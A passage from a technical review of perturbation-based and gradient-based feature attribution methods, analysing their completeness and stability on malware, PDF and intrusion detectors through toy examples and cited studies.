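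Both surrogates expose the back door when applied to the flagged app. Under G, copies that keep x3 but lack x4 score 0, and they make up a quarter of the copies in the unweighted fit. That fit gives 0.375 to each permission and to x4, and −0.375 to x3. The Shapley values, which sum to 1, are about 0.417 for each permission and for x4, and −0.25 for x3. IG gave zero to x3 and x4, so in this case querying the model from outside reveals more than reading its gradients along one line.

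### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argue that a single linear model is too crude for security. The boundary between two verdicts may bend close to the input, and adjacent features, such as the bytes of a program, depend on each other. They therefore fit a mixture of K linear models, in which a copy's output y follows the distribution

y ~ Σ πk · N(βk · x, σk²).

Here πk is the share of component k, βk is its list of coefficients, and N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. Guo and colleagues also write the mixture as a weighted sum of linear functions, but such a sum would itself be linear. The model can follow a nonlinear boundary only because different copies can belong to different components.

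LEMNA creates copies as LIME does, by deleting random features, but its objective has no proximity weight. It fits the mixture by expectation-maximisation. Starting from a guess, the algorithm assigns each copy to a component, refits each component to its copies, and repeats the two steps until little changes. Each refit obeys a constraint called fused lasso,

Σj |βkj − βk(j−1)| ≤ S,

which limits how much the coefficients of adjacent features can differ. LEMNA then reports the coefficients of the one component that best approximates the boundary near the input. Guo and colleagues used 500 copies and six components, and an explanation took about ten seconds.

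On the flagged app, the two components y = x1 and y = x2 are enough for a perfect fit. Copies with both permissions or neither fit both components, and copies with one permission fit one of them. The perfect fit needs both components, but LEMNA reports only one to the analyst. Because the two fit equally well around the app, LEMNA can attribute 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, or the reverse, depending on the initial guess. Either way, the attributions sum to 1 and omit a permission that matters.

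The attributions also depend on the threshold S. Guo and colleagues set it to 10,000 for malicious PDF files, which makes the constraint irrelevant here. They set it to 0.0001 for binary code. With that value, the ten coefficients of the toy detector could differ by at most 0.0001, so the eight unused features would get almost the same attributions as the permissions.

### When every copy gets the same answer

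The clean app has neither permission, so deleting features cannot change its score. All its copies score 0, so the best linear fit is zero everywhere, and all three methods return ten zeros.

If LIME and KernelSHAP could query every possible copy, they would return only zeros for exactly the 256 apps that have neither permission. IG and DeepLIFT fail on the same 256 apps. Access to the weights therefore does not improve coverage on this detector if the surrogate methods can query every copy rather than a sample.

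The failure occurs because a regression attributes differences in output to differences in the features. If the outputs do not differ, the intercept alone fits them perfectly and every coefficient is zero. Warnecke and colleagues explain that this affects benign apps in particular because a few features make an app malicious, while many make it benign. Deleting the malicious features usually changes the verdict to benign, but deleting benign ones seldom changes it to malicious. Ideally, about half of the copies would get the opposite verdict. The researchers found that 5 per cent can be enough for a non-degenerate explanation, but most samples fell short of that for one of their Android detectors.

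This account assumes that the method receives hard labels (verdicts such as "benign"). Many models also return a real-valued score, and LIME accepts either. If deleting a feature raises the probability of malware from 0.02 to 0.03, the verdict stays the same, but the regression has a difference to fit. An explanation based on scores can therefore be non-empty even when there are few opposite verdicts. An outside auditor who receives only verdicts cannot use this approach.

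Scores do not guarantee coverage either. The toy detector's real-valued score is still constant on all copies of the clean app. A probability very close to 1 may round to exactly 1 on every copy. Lasso can also set all coefficients to zero if the variation is small relative to its penalty. Warnecke and colleagues used such a penalty in their version of LIME.

Another remedy is to replace deleted features with values from real inputs. In Patel's experiment, KernelSHAP took these values from 40 rows of training data, and the attributions then summed to f(x) minus the average output on those rows. Suppose the background for the toy detector contains equal numbers of apps with both permissions, only x1, only x2, and neither. Its average score is 0.75, and the clean app gets −0.375 for each permission, which correctly shows that their absence kept the score down. No app scores 0.75, so none gets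 an empty explanation. But if all the background apps lack both permissions, the clean app again gets zero for each permission.

### Rare combinations of features

Even when some copies would get a different answer, the sample may not contain any of them. Suppose the output changes only when a copy lacks k particular features at once. If each copy loses each feature with probability one half, it shows the change with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that none of N independent copies shows it is

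(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ.

| k | Chance per copy | Missed by 500 copies | Missed by 5,000 copies | Copies for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 14% | below 0.01% | about 770 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 61% | 0.8% | about 3,100 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 98% | 86% | about 98,000 |

Warnecke and colleagues used 500 copies for LIME and LEMNA. Requiring only one copy to show a change is also a weak condition. At k = 5, about 3 per cent of copies are expected to show it, already below the 5 per cent that can be enough for a usable regression.

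This can happen when an input contains more evidence than the prediction requires. For example, a detector might flag any app that has at least one of ten suspicious features. If an app has all ten, the detector flags every copy except one with all ten removed. In 61 per cent of runs, a sample of 500 copies contains no such copy, and LIME gives all ten features a weight of zero. An attacker could leave the analyst without an explanation by adding suspicious features to an app that the detector already flags.

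KernelSHAP avoids this failure because it always uses the output at the baseline, where all ten features are missing. Its attributions must sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero, and the exact Shapley values are 0.1 each. With feature selection off, KernelSHAP can return all zeros only if the output for the input equals the baseline output, or the average output over the background data if it uses a background dataset.

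The figures in the table depend on the sampling rule. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of features to keep, with all numbers equally likely, and then choose which features to keep. Under this rule, k particular features are missing together in about one copy in k + 1. For k = 10, this is one copy in eleven, so a sample of 500 is practically certain to include a copy that lacks all ten. However, the proximity kernel gives heavily altered copies little weight.

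Ribeiro and colleagues' rule does worse on other combinations. If the output changes only when a copy lacks five particular features and keeps five others, the rule produces such a copy once in 2,772 draws, compared with once in 1,024 for independent deletions. A sample of 500 copies then misses the change 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for independent deletions. An attacker who knows the sampling rule can choose a combination that it rarely produces.

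### Variation between runs

Random sampling can also produce different explanations for the same input on different runs. In the unweighted fit on the flagged app, with 500 copies, the eight unused features typically get coefficients about 0.02 above or below zero. The permissions stay near 0.5 and keep the top two places, but the order of the other eight is random. A list of the ten most important features can therefore change between runs even when the important ones are stable.

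When Warnecke and colleagues repeated their runs, the surrogate methods were far less stable than gradients, IG and LRP, which returned the same top features every time. The table gives the average share of the top ten features that two runs had in common, or of the top 50 for DAMD, a detector that reads the code of entire Android apps.

| System | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ (Android malware) | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 |
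| Mimicus+ (malicious PDF files) | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 |
| DAMD (Android malware) | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| VulDeePecker (vulnerable source code) | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 |

None of the three methods reached one half on any system. Input size explains part of the result. DAMD's inputs have up to 520,000 features, and 500 copies cannot determine that many coefficients. But Mimicus+ inputs have only 135 features, and more than half of the top ten still changed.

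Patel obtained much steadier results on a smaller problem, a model with 12 features that predicts income from census data. The rankings from two runs had a median correlation of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features were typically the same. Age's share of all attributions varied about five times as much between runs with LIME as with KernelSHAP. However, LIME evaluated the model on only 5,000 copies, while KernelSHAP evaluated it on 60,000 inputs (1,500 combinations of features, each with 40 background rows).

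More queries should help if the error comes mainly from chance. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that KernelSHAP's error was almost entirely variance, with virtually no bias, so averaging several runs should bring the attributions closer to the true Shapley values. Fixing the random seed would make every run identical, but the analyst would then see the same arbitrary sample each time and could not tell how much the attributions would change with another.

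### The choice of perturbations

Some differences remain no matter how many perturbed copies the method draws, because they depend on how the copies are generated. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring dependencies between features, and notes that the width of the neighbourhood is hard to set when there are many features. *ABLE* (2025) also finds that the surrogate's quality depends largely on which points are sampled.

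Poyiadzi and colleagues showed how the size of the sampled region affects a surrogate for a neural network with two input features. They sampled 2,000 points from a circle around one input and fitted a linear classifier to the network's predictions. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle but negative in smaller ones, so whether the feature counted for or against the same prediction depended on the radius. As the circle shrank, the surrogate generally became more accurate but described less of the model.

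For images, the choice includes what replaces a removed patch. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images and measured how well their rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889. Two variants, LILI and LIME-G, fill the gaps with generated image content. Their copies were more realistic, but their explanations were less repeatable, with scores of 0.852 and 0.723.

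Linear surrogates can fit very poorly in intrusion detection, where a model classifies network traffic. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (June 2026), Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene tested LIME on four classifiers. They combined five probability distributions for the perturbations with three types of surrogate, and ran each combination 30 times with 5,000 copies. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. With Gaussian perturbations and XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, the linear surrogate's R² was only 0.047. Patel's linear surrogates did better, with a median R² of 0.545, but still missed almost half of the variation.

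Replacing the linear surrogate with a decision tree raised R² to about 1 for several distributions. In the researchers' examples of tree surrogates, the overlap between the top ten features of different runs ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. These results come from only three test inputs. A large enough tree can also memorise the copies used to fit it, so an R² of 1 is informative only if the researchers measured it on new copies. Switching to a tree also loses additive completeness, because a tree has no coefficients that must add up to the model's output.

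The model's own answers may also be unreliable on altered inputs. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) examined whether models remain calibrated on altered inputs. They found substantial miscalibration across models for tables and images, and it often grew with the share of features they altered.

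The proposed remedy, ReCalX, divides the model's raw class scores by a number called a temperature before converting them into probabilities. It learns a separate temperature for each range of perturbation strength. A single temperature learned on unaltered inputs sometimes made calibration worse. For one image model, it increased the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008. ReCalX also made explanations less sensitive to tiny changes in the input. For LIME on the same model, average sensitivity fell from 1.498 to 1.155.

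Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort one explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference from the explanation of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2·CE + √(8 · log(1/δ)),

where CE is the largest calibration error over all sets of altered features. At 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone is about 4.9. But Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference between two lists of them can never exceed 4. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for KernelSHAP at that confidence, even if the calibration error is zero, and the case for ReCalX rests on the experiments.

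Recalibration does not fix empty explanations based on hard labels. Dividing all the class scores by the same positive number never changes which class ranks highest, so copies that had the same label before recalibration still have the same label afterwards.

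## Measured completeness in security classifiers

White-box and surrogate methods can both return empty explanations for the ten-feature toy detector, but that example cannot show how often they do so for a detector trained on real data. Security researchers have been trying to measure this frequency since 2019. They all call the result completeness, although they count different things.

### Counting the copies that change the verdict

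Warnecke and colleagues, who introduced the criterion, compared six methods (gradients, IG, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) on four neural networks that detect Android malware, malicious PDF files or vulnerable source code. For LIME and LEMNA, they generated 500 altered copies of each input. To measure completeness, they counted how many copies the detector put in the opposite class from the original. They then calculated how many inputs had at least 25 such copies (5 per cent), the share they had found to be enough in some cases.

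| System | Benign inputs that reach 5% | Malicious or vulnerable inputs that reach 5% | All inputs that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 24.2% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| DAMD | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| VulDeePecker | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% |
| Mimicus+ | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% |

Almost every malicious input passes the completeness test, but benign inputs often fail, especially in the two Android detectors, because deleting features rarely makes a benign app look like malware.

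The table comes from the paper's appendix, and its first figure, 24.2 per cent, conflicts with the main text, where 31 per cent of benign Drebin+ apps reach the threshold. The appendix's prose gives a third figure, 32.6 per cent. The researchers conclude in the main text that more than 65 per cent of the whole dataset has degenerate explanations, which fits the 31 per cent. Drebin contains 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, so 95.7 per cent are benign. If 69 per cent of the benign apps and 2.9 per cent of the malicious ones fall short of the threshold, the total is 66.2 per cent, close to the 66.3 per cent in the table. If only 24.2 per cent of the benign apps reached it, the total would be 72.7 per cent, so the 24.2 per cent is probably a mistake.

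The appendix also gives two figures for benign DAMD apps, 2.8 and 5.9 per cent, and two averages for the inputs that fall short across the four systems, 29 and 33.15 per cent. None of these discrepancies changes the main finding that most benign Android apps gave the surrogate methods very little usable information.

Those apps may not all have received degenerate explanations. Warnecke and colleagues counted verdicts on copies of the apps, not empty explanations. A regression may still produce attributions from 20 changed verdicts out of 500, and it may fail with 30, since 25 are enough only "in some cases". The number of empty explanations could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

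The count works well for LIME on the toy detector. If each feature is missing from half of the copies, the verdict changes in 25 per cent of copies for an app with both suspicious permissions, 50 per cent for an app with one, and none for an app with neither. The apps that fail the test are therefore exactly those for which LIME gives empty explanations.

The 5 per cent threshold works less well for KernelSHAP. If an app has ten suspicious features, any one of which is enough to flag it, far fewer than 5 per cent of its copies change verdict, but KernelSHAP can still explain the flag because it always uses the baseline. Warnecke and colleagues report one set of shares for each detector, although the three surrogate methods do not all have the same requirements for their copies.

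This also affects how to read their example in which SHAP assigned zero to every feature of a benign Drebin+ app. They say the zeros arose because the random perturbations failed to change the label. But if the detector also classifies the empty baseline as benign, and SHAP receives only class labels, the attributions must sum to zero regardless of the perturbations. More perturbed copies would help only if the detector classified some of them as malicious.

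### Deleting features and adding them

Part of the difficulty with benign apps comes from only deleting features. Deleting features from the clean app cannot make the toy detector classify it as malicious, but adding either permission to a copy would.

Warnecke and colleagues describe Quantitative Input Influence, which does change features in both directions, but they left it out of their comparison. For binary features, the method flips one feature at a time and gives that feature a relevance of 1 if the class changes and 0 otherwise. For the clean app, it gives 1 to each permission and 0 to the other eight features, so the analyst learns that the app passed because both permissions were absent.

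For the flagged app, however, it returns ten zeros, because removing either permission leaves the other. It fails on the 256 apps that have both permissions, while LIME, KernelSHAP, IG and DeepLIFT fail on the 256 that have neither. Warnecke and colleagues observed that the method gives many features a meaningless relevance of zero, and that extending it to sets of features did not solve the problem.

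Flipping several features at once would explain both toy apps. But with a real detector that has thousands of possible features, adding features at random would produce apps that no developer would write, and the detector's verdicts on those apps may be of little use in explaining its verdicts on ordinary ones.

### What the 2019 study left unmeasured

Warnecke and colleagues did not test the completeness of gradients, IG or LRP. Their summary table gives all three a tick because they regard these methods as complete by definition. They could easily have measured completeness directly by running each method on the test inputs and counting the lists that contain only zeros. On the toy detector, all three methods produce such lists.

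Another of their experiments shows that a method with the tick for completeness can return a non-empty list and still miss the features that matter. They removed the features that each method ranked highest and tracked the score of the original class. If the method has found features that matter, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. On DAMD, the area was 0.499 for IG and 0.504 for LRP but 0.858 for gradients, whose top features had little effect on the detector. Averaged over the four systems, gradients scored 0.600, slightly worse than LIME's 0.582, although gradients have the tick for completeness and LIME does not.

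The researchers recommend IG and LRP for security, and advise against perturbation-based methods unless the analyst can compensate for missing explanations. When a company keeps the parameters private, they suggest either LIME, which performed best among the black-box methods, or training a surrogate of the network and explaining that. The measurements support the warning about benign Android apps. Nobody measured the completeness of IG and LRP, so a better reason to prefer them is that they also did best overall on the feature-removal test.

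### Changing the most important features

Later studies of network security replaced the count of copies with another test. In *E-XAI* (2024), Arreche, Guntur and colleagues evaluated SHAP and LIME on three network traffic datasets with seven types of model, including neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. They used the same six criteria as Warnecke and colleagues and concluded that the methods needed to improve on all six before use in production.

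*On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah, 2024) applied the criteria to autonomous driving, using two datasets and six models. Neither SHAP nor LIME achieved full completeness. LIME did better on individual samples, while SHAP did better on anomalous samples taken together.

In January 2025, Arreche and Abdallah ran the test on DeepLIFT, IG and LRP, which are white-box methods. The test starts with the explanation's highest-ranked feature and sets it to each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the network's predicted class changes at any of these values, the explanation counts as valid. If not, the test sets the feature to |v − 1|, where v is the original value, and moves on to the next feature. The completeness score is the percentage of samples whose class changes.

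The rule for moving on to the next feature makes a large change only to features with original values near 0 or 1. A feature that started at 0.5 returns to 0.5, so the test then varies the next feature as though it had never changed this one.

Arreche and Abdallah tested 100 samples from each class and changed only the top two features. Their datasets include RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 (29 features), NSL-KDD (41) and CICIDS-2017 (78).

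| Dataset | Class of traffic | DeepLIFT | IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | Normal | 0% | 90% | 96% |
| | Denial of service | 24% | 84% | 99% |
| | Port scan | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| CICIDS-2017 | Normal | 87% | 40% | 81% |
| | Denial of service | 43% | 83% | 97% |
| | Port scan | 98% | 31% | 0% |
| | Botnet | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| | Brute force | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| | Infiltration | 98% | 3% | 0% |
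| | Web attack | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| NSL-KDD | Normal | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| | Denial of service | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| | Probe | 12% | 16% | 24% |
| | User to root | 13% | 46% | 20% |
| | Remote to local | 30% | 34% | 33% |

No method did well on every dataset. LRP scored 96 to 100 per cent on RoEduNet but 0 per cent on two kinds of attack in CICIDS-2017. DeepLIFT, by contrast, averaged 86 per cent on CICIDS-2017 and 8 per cent on RoEduNet. On NSL-KDD, every score was between 3 and 46 per cent.

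Arreche and Abdallah state that a single invalid explanation disqualifies a method. By that rule, all three methods fail on all three datasets. Even LRP's perfect score on 100 port scans is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The scores also depend on both the quality of the explanation and the fragility of the network. A poor explanation will score well if a small change to almost any feature alters the predicted class, and a good one will score badly if the network resists such changes. Arreche and Abdallah infer that explanations for the attacks in RoEduNet are of higher quality because smaller changes were enough to flip the class, but the same result could mean that this network's predictions are easier to change. Comparing the scores with those for two randomly chosen features would help to separate these possibilities, but their tables do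 not include this comparison.

The completeness measure also scores a sample that moves from one type of attack to another the same as one that moves from attack to normal traffic, though an analyst would care much more about the second.

### The argument for inherent completeness

Despite these scores, Arreche and Abdallah maintain that white-box methods are inherently complete, mainly because these methods have access to the model itself. That access does not rule out the empty explanations that the toy detector produced. Both authors also give reasons for discounting the low scores.

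They attribute many failures to the limit of two features. They chose this limit because iNNvestigate, the software that computed IG and LRP, used so much memory in repeated runs that it often crashed. The limit can cause failures, but it doesn't account for the differences between methods. On RoEduNet's port scans, changing LRP's top two features was enough to flip all 100 samples, while changing DeepLIFT's top two flipped none.

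They also argue that an invalid explanation from a white-box method probably indicates a problem in the model. If so, methods that explain the same model should tend to fail on the same classes. But when LRP and IG were run in the same software on CICIDS-2017, LRP scored 47 per cent for botnet traffic and IG scored 0, while for port scans IG scored 31 per cent and LRP scored 0. A low score with one method is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the network, and an analyst who retrained the detector because of it could waste a lot of time.

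Their comparison with the *E-XAI* results is less favourable to white-box methods than their statement that these matched or outperformed black-box ones even with fewer features. On NSL-KDD, SHAP was best or equal best for all five classes. On CICIDS-2017 the results were mixed, with SHAP ahead or level on normal, brute-force and botnet traffic and LIME worst overall. On RoEduNet, IG and LRP were clearly ahead on normal traffic but slightly behind SHAP and LIME on both kinds of attack. Their summary table gives the advantage in completeness to white-box methods on RoEduNet, to black-box methods on NSL-KDD and to both on CICIDS-2017.

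Arreche and Abdallah also recommend validating the completeness of LRP, IG and DeepLIFT explanations before using them in practice. This is sensible advice because access to a model's weights does not guarantee that its explanations are complete.

### Where the two tests disagree

Counting copies in the opposite class tests whether a surrogate has enough variation to fit. Changing the top-ranked features tests whether those features can alter the classifier's decision. The second test is therefore much closer to Warnecke and colleagues' feature-removal experiment than to their definition of completeness. Neither test checks directly for empty explanations.

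A variation on the toy detector illustrates the difference. Suppose there are three suspicious permissions and the score is min(1, x1 + x2 + x3). For an app with all three, IG, DeepLIFT and exact Shapley values give 1/3 to each permission and zero to everything else. This explanation is reasonable because the three permissions have identical roles and the attributions sum to 1. But any one permission keeps the score at 1, so changing the top two never flips the class, and the explanation would be invalid under Arreche and Abdallah's test with two features. The app passes the copy count easily because one copy in eight lacks all three permissions.

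The clean app shows the opposite. None of its copies changes verdict, so it fails the copy count, and IG returns ten zeros. Ten equal attributions have no true ranking, so the software has to break the tie. If it keeps the features in their original order, x1 comes first. Raising x1 to 1 makes the detector flag the app, so the test counts an empty explanation as valid. If the software breaks ties at random, this happens 38 per cent of the time.

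The table adds the original flagged app and the app with ten suspicious features, any one of which is enough for a flag.

| App | IG attributions | Copies in the opposite class | Reaches 5%? | Class flips when the top two features change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two suspicious features, both present | 0.5 each | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Three suspicious features, all present | 1/3 each | 12.5% | Yes | No |
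| Two suspicious features, both absent | All zeros | 0% | No | Depends on how software breaks ties |
| Ten suspicious features, all present | 0.1 each | 0.1% | No | No |

The app with ten suspicious features has a correct, non-empty explanation but fails both tests, while the only app with an empty explanation can pass one of them. Scores on these tests therefore do not establish whether a method has coverage completeness.

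### Two features against five

Another problem with comparing the white-box and black-box scores is that Arreche and Abdallah changed up to two features for the white-box methods, while the earlier study changed up to five for SHAP and LIME. With eleven values per feature, that allows 22 attempts to flip the class for the white-box methods and 55 for SHAP and LIME.

For the app with three suspicious permissions, the correct explanation scores 0 per cent when tested on two features and 100 per cent when tested on five, although the explanation, the app and the detector are the same. A random ranking tested on five features would on average score higher than the correct explanation tested on two, because five features chosen at random from ten include all three permissions 8.3 per cent of the time.

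The test follows the ranking and stops at the first flip, so a test allowed five features begins with the same attempts as a test allowed two. For a given model, sample and ranking, allowing more features can therefore raise the score but not lower it. A white-box method that leads with two features would also lead with five, so the unequal limits cannot explain LRP's lead on normal RoEduNet traffic. But where SHAP leads, as on NSL-KDD, its three additional features could account for the entire lead.

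Arreche and Abdallah are right that their white-box scores might have been higher with five features, but this does not establish how much higher, or whether they would have overtaken SHAP. Raising the limit also makes the test less useful for separating good explanations from bad ones. If it allowed all the features, even a ranking that put the three permissions last would eventually flip the class. Five features are 17 per cent of the inputs in RoEduNet but 6 per cent in CICIDS-2017, so the same limit is not equally strict on every dataset.

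The two studies also used different models. The white-box scores come from neural networks, while the black-box study tested seven types of model, some of which may have predictions that are easier to flip. iNNvestigate could not process a network's final softmax layer, which converts class scores into probabilities, and Arreche and Abdallah suspect that leaving it out affected the results. A fair comparison would run every method on the same network and samples, with the same number of features.

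### Comparing explanations with an attack

The most recent of these studies, Munilla and Khammas's *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), uses another measure. It tests SHAP and LIME on traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras, routers and sensors, using three datasets and four types of model. The completeness test uses 100 samples per dataset.

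The completeness test compares each explanation with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change δ to an input x that alters the model's prediction. It follows the path x + αδ as α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each step, the completeness score is the share of samples for which at least one of the explanation's top k features is among those the attack has changed. The idea is that a feature the attack needs to change must matter to the prediction.

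SHAP scored higher than LIME on all three datasets. On the BoT-IoT dataset, LIME's top features were rarely the ones that DeepFool changed. Munilla and Khammas plot these results as curves without giving percentages, and report that SHAP's overlap grows as α increases.

That growth is hard to reconcile with the formula. At step α, feature i has changed by αδi. For any α above zero, this is non-zero exactly when δi is non-zero, so the same features have changed at every step from 0.1 to 1. The curve should jump once and then stay flat. It can rise gradually only if the software doesn't count changes below some size, and then the score depends on that cut-off.

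The test may also be too easy to pass. Consider a linear model with score f(x) = w · x + b and a class boundary at zero. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

which alters every feature that has a non-zero weight. If every feature has some weight, however small, any explanation with at least one feature overlaps with the attack. Even an attack that changes few features leaves a lot to chance. The N-BaIoT dataset has 115 features. If DeepFool changed ten of them, a random list of ten would include at least one of those 61 per cent of the time. SHAP's lead over LIME does suggest that it finds the attacked features more often, but without a comparison with random lists, its score is difficult to interpret.

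Munilla and Khammas also measured how many of each explanation's top ten features remained after the attack. LIME kept more than SHAP on every dataset: 85 per cent against 45 on BoT-IoT, 85 against 80 on Edge-IIoT, and 43 against 32 on N-BaIoT. In another experiment, they trained the models with an artificial feature unrelated to the task. After the attack, this feature ranked prominently in LIME's explanations on all three datasets. An explanation can therefore be non-empty and fairly stable while pointing an analyst to an irrelevant feature.

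These results mix black-box and white-box methods. Munilla and Khammas calculated SHAP values with either KernelExplainer, which only queries the model, or DeepExplainer, which reads the network's internals, depending on the type of model. Arreche and Abdallah used DeepExplainer to produce the results they list under DeepLIFT. Some of SHAP's advantage over LIME in the 2026 study may therefore come from white-box access.

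## What a correct sum does not show

Checking additive completeness takes two queries to the model and no test set. The check catches numerical errors, but it is weak evidence that each feature got the right share.

### Any list can be rescaled

Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, point out that anyone can correct the sum afterwards by multiplying every attribution by

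(f(x) − f(x′)) / (a1 + … + an).

This works for any list that does not sum to zero, including a flat map, which gives every pixel of an image the same value and so explains nothing. For the flagged app, a flat list gives each of the ten features 0.1. It sums to 1, as IG's list does, although the detector ignores eight of those features.

IG and exact Shapley values need no rescaling, and they give the eight unused features zero. The zeros follow from Sensitivity(b), a property separate from completeness. An auditor who receives only the finished list of attributions cannot tell from its sum how it was produced.

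A good explanation can also have the wrong sum. Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image and does not satisfy additive completeness, with IG, which does, on two common scores. Insertion starts from a black image, restores the pixels in order of attribution and averages the probability of the predicted class over the steps; higher is better. Deletion removes the pixels in the same order, so lower is better. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the DenseNet201 network, Grad-CAM did much better than IG on insertion (57.95 against 44.08) and slightly worse on deletion (13.04 against 11.20).

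### A correct sum for every part

Their remedy is to apply the rule to parts of the input as well as the whole. Let m be a mask that keeps some pixels and blacks out the rest, and let xᵐ be the masked image. An attribution satisfies local completeness for m if the attributions of the kept pixels sum to f(xᵐ) − f(x′). The difference between the two sides is the completeness gap:

gap(m) = f(xᵐ) − f(x′) − Σ ai, summed over the pixels that m keeps.

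In one illustration, a network gives a response of 0.8 to a photograph of an owl and to three masked versions that leave the owl visible. If no attribution is negative, only pixels kept in all four versions can have a non-zero value. These pixels form a stripe around the owl. A map that gives every pixel the same value would fail, because masking would reduce the sum of the attributions without changing the response.

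For most inputs, no attribution makes every gap zero. On the flagged app, keeping only x1 gives a response of 1, keeping only x2 gives 1, and keeping both also gives 1, so a1, a2 and a1 + a2 would all have to equal 1, which is impossible. The method, called SLOC, therefore makes the gaps small. It draws random masks and minimises the average of gap(m)² / (2|m|), where |m| is the number of pixels kept, plus penalties that favour smooth and sparse maps.

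SLOC only queries the model, and it fits a linear function of the mask, so it is a local surrogate method like LIME, with different weights and no free intercept. If the toy detector had only its two suspicious permissions, and the three non-empty masks were equally common, SLOC without penalties would give each permission 0.75, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1. KernelSHAP's total is exact, but its errors are larger on copies with one permission.

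Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods. The table shows some of the results for DenseNet201.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOC, best map kept | 9.39 | 65.79 | 56.40 |
| SLOC | 9.12 | 60.53 | 51.41 |
| LTX (learned masks) | 12.95 | 59.69 | 46.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.04 | 57.95 | 44.91 |
| IG | 11.20 | 44.08 | 32.88 |

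The version in the first row has an unfair advantage because it tracks the last column's score during fitting and keeps the map that scores best. Plain SLOC still leads, but it is fitted to the network's outputs on partly blacked-out images, which is nearly what the two scores measure. A more independent test used FunnyBirds, a dataset with known importance scores for parts of each bird. SLOC scored 0.78 against 0.73 for the best rival on one network, and 0.88 against 0.87 on another. It was less accurate at outlining objects, with an overlap with human-drawn outlines of 0.56, against 0.66 for the best method.

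### Equal attributions and opposite behaviour

People often read an attribution as a prediction of how the model's output would change if the inputs changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. A loan applicant may likewise want to know whether raising their credit score would help.

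Additive completeness fits such questions badly because it ties the explanation to a baseline that may be far away. Dropping the baseline does not work either, because the attributions would then have to sum to the output itself. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives the example of a model that always returns the same non-zero number c. No feature affects the output, so every attribution should be zero, and zeros cannot sum to c. The paper also proves that additive completeness contradicts a local version of the rule that irrelevant features get zero. For the flagged app, a purely local rule would give ten zeros, as plain gradients do, but additive completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1.

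Suppose a model's score f(t) depends on one numerical feature t, with t = 1 for the input and t = 0 for the baseline. Additive completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). The table gives four continuous models.

| Model | Score for t from 0 to 0.75 | Score for t from 0.75 to 1.25 | Effect of raising t slightly from 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t | t | Rises | 1 |
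| B | 5t/3 | 2 − t | Falls | 1 |
| C | 4t/3 | 1 | None | 1 |
| D | 1 − t/3 | t | Rises | 0 |

The attributions of models A, B, C and D all have the correct sum. Yet A, B and C have the same attribution even though they behave differently near the input, and A and D have different attributions even though they are identical near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any input and any local behaviour if four conditions hold:

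- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline inputs. With a single baseline input, this is additive completeness.
- The method is linear in a restricted sense. If f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fn(xn), the attribution of feature i is the one it would get from fi alone.
- The feature can vary continuously within some distance δ of its value, and some of the baseline lies further away than that.
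- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Now let a user decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "raising this feature raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score", from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that

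specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

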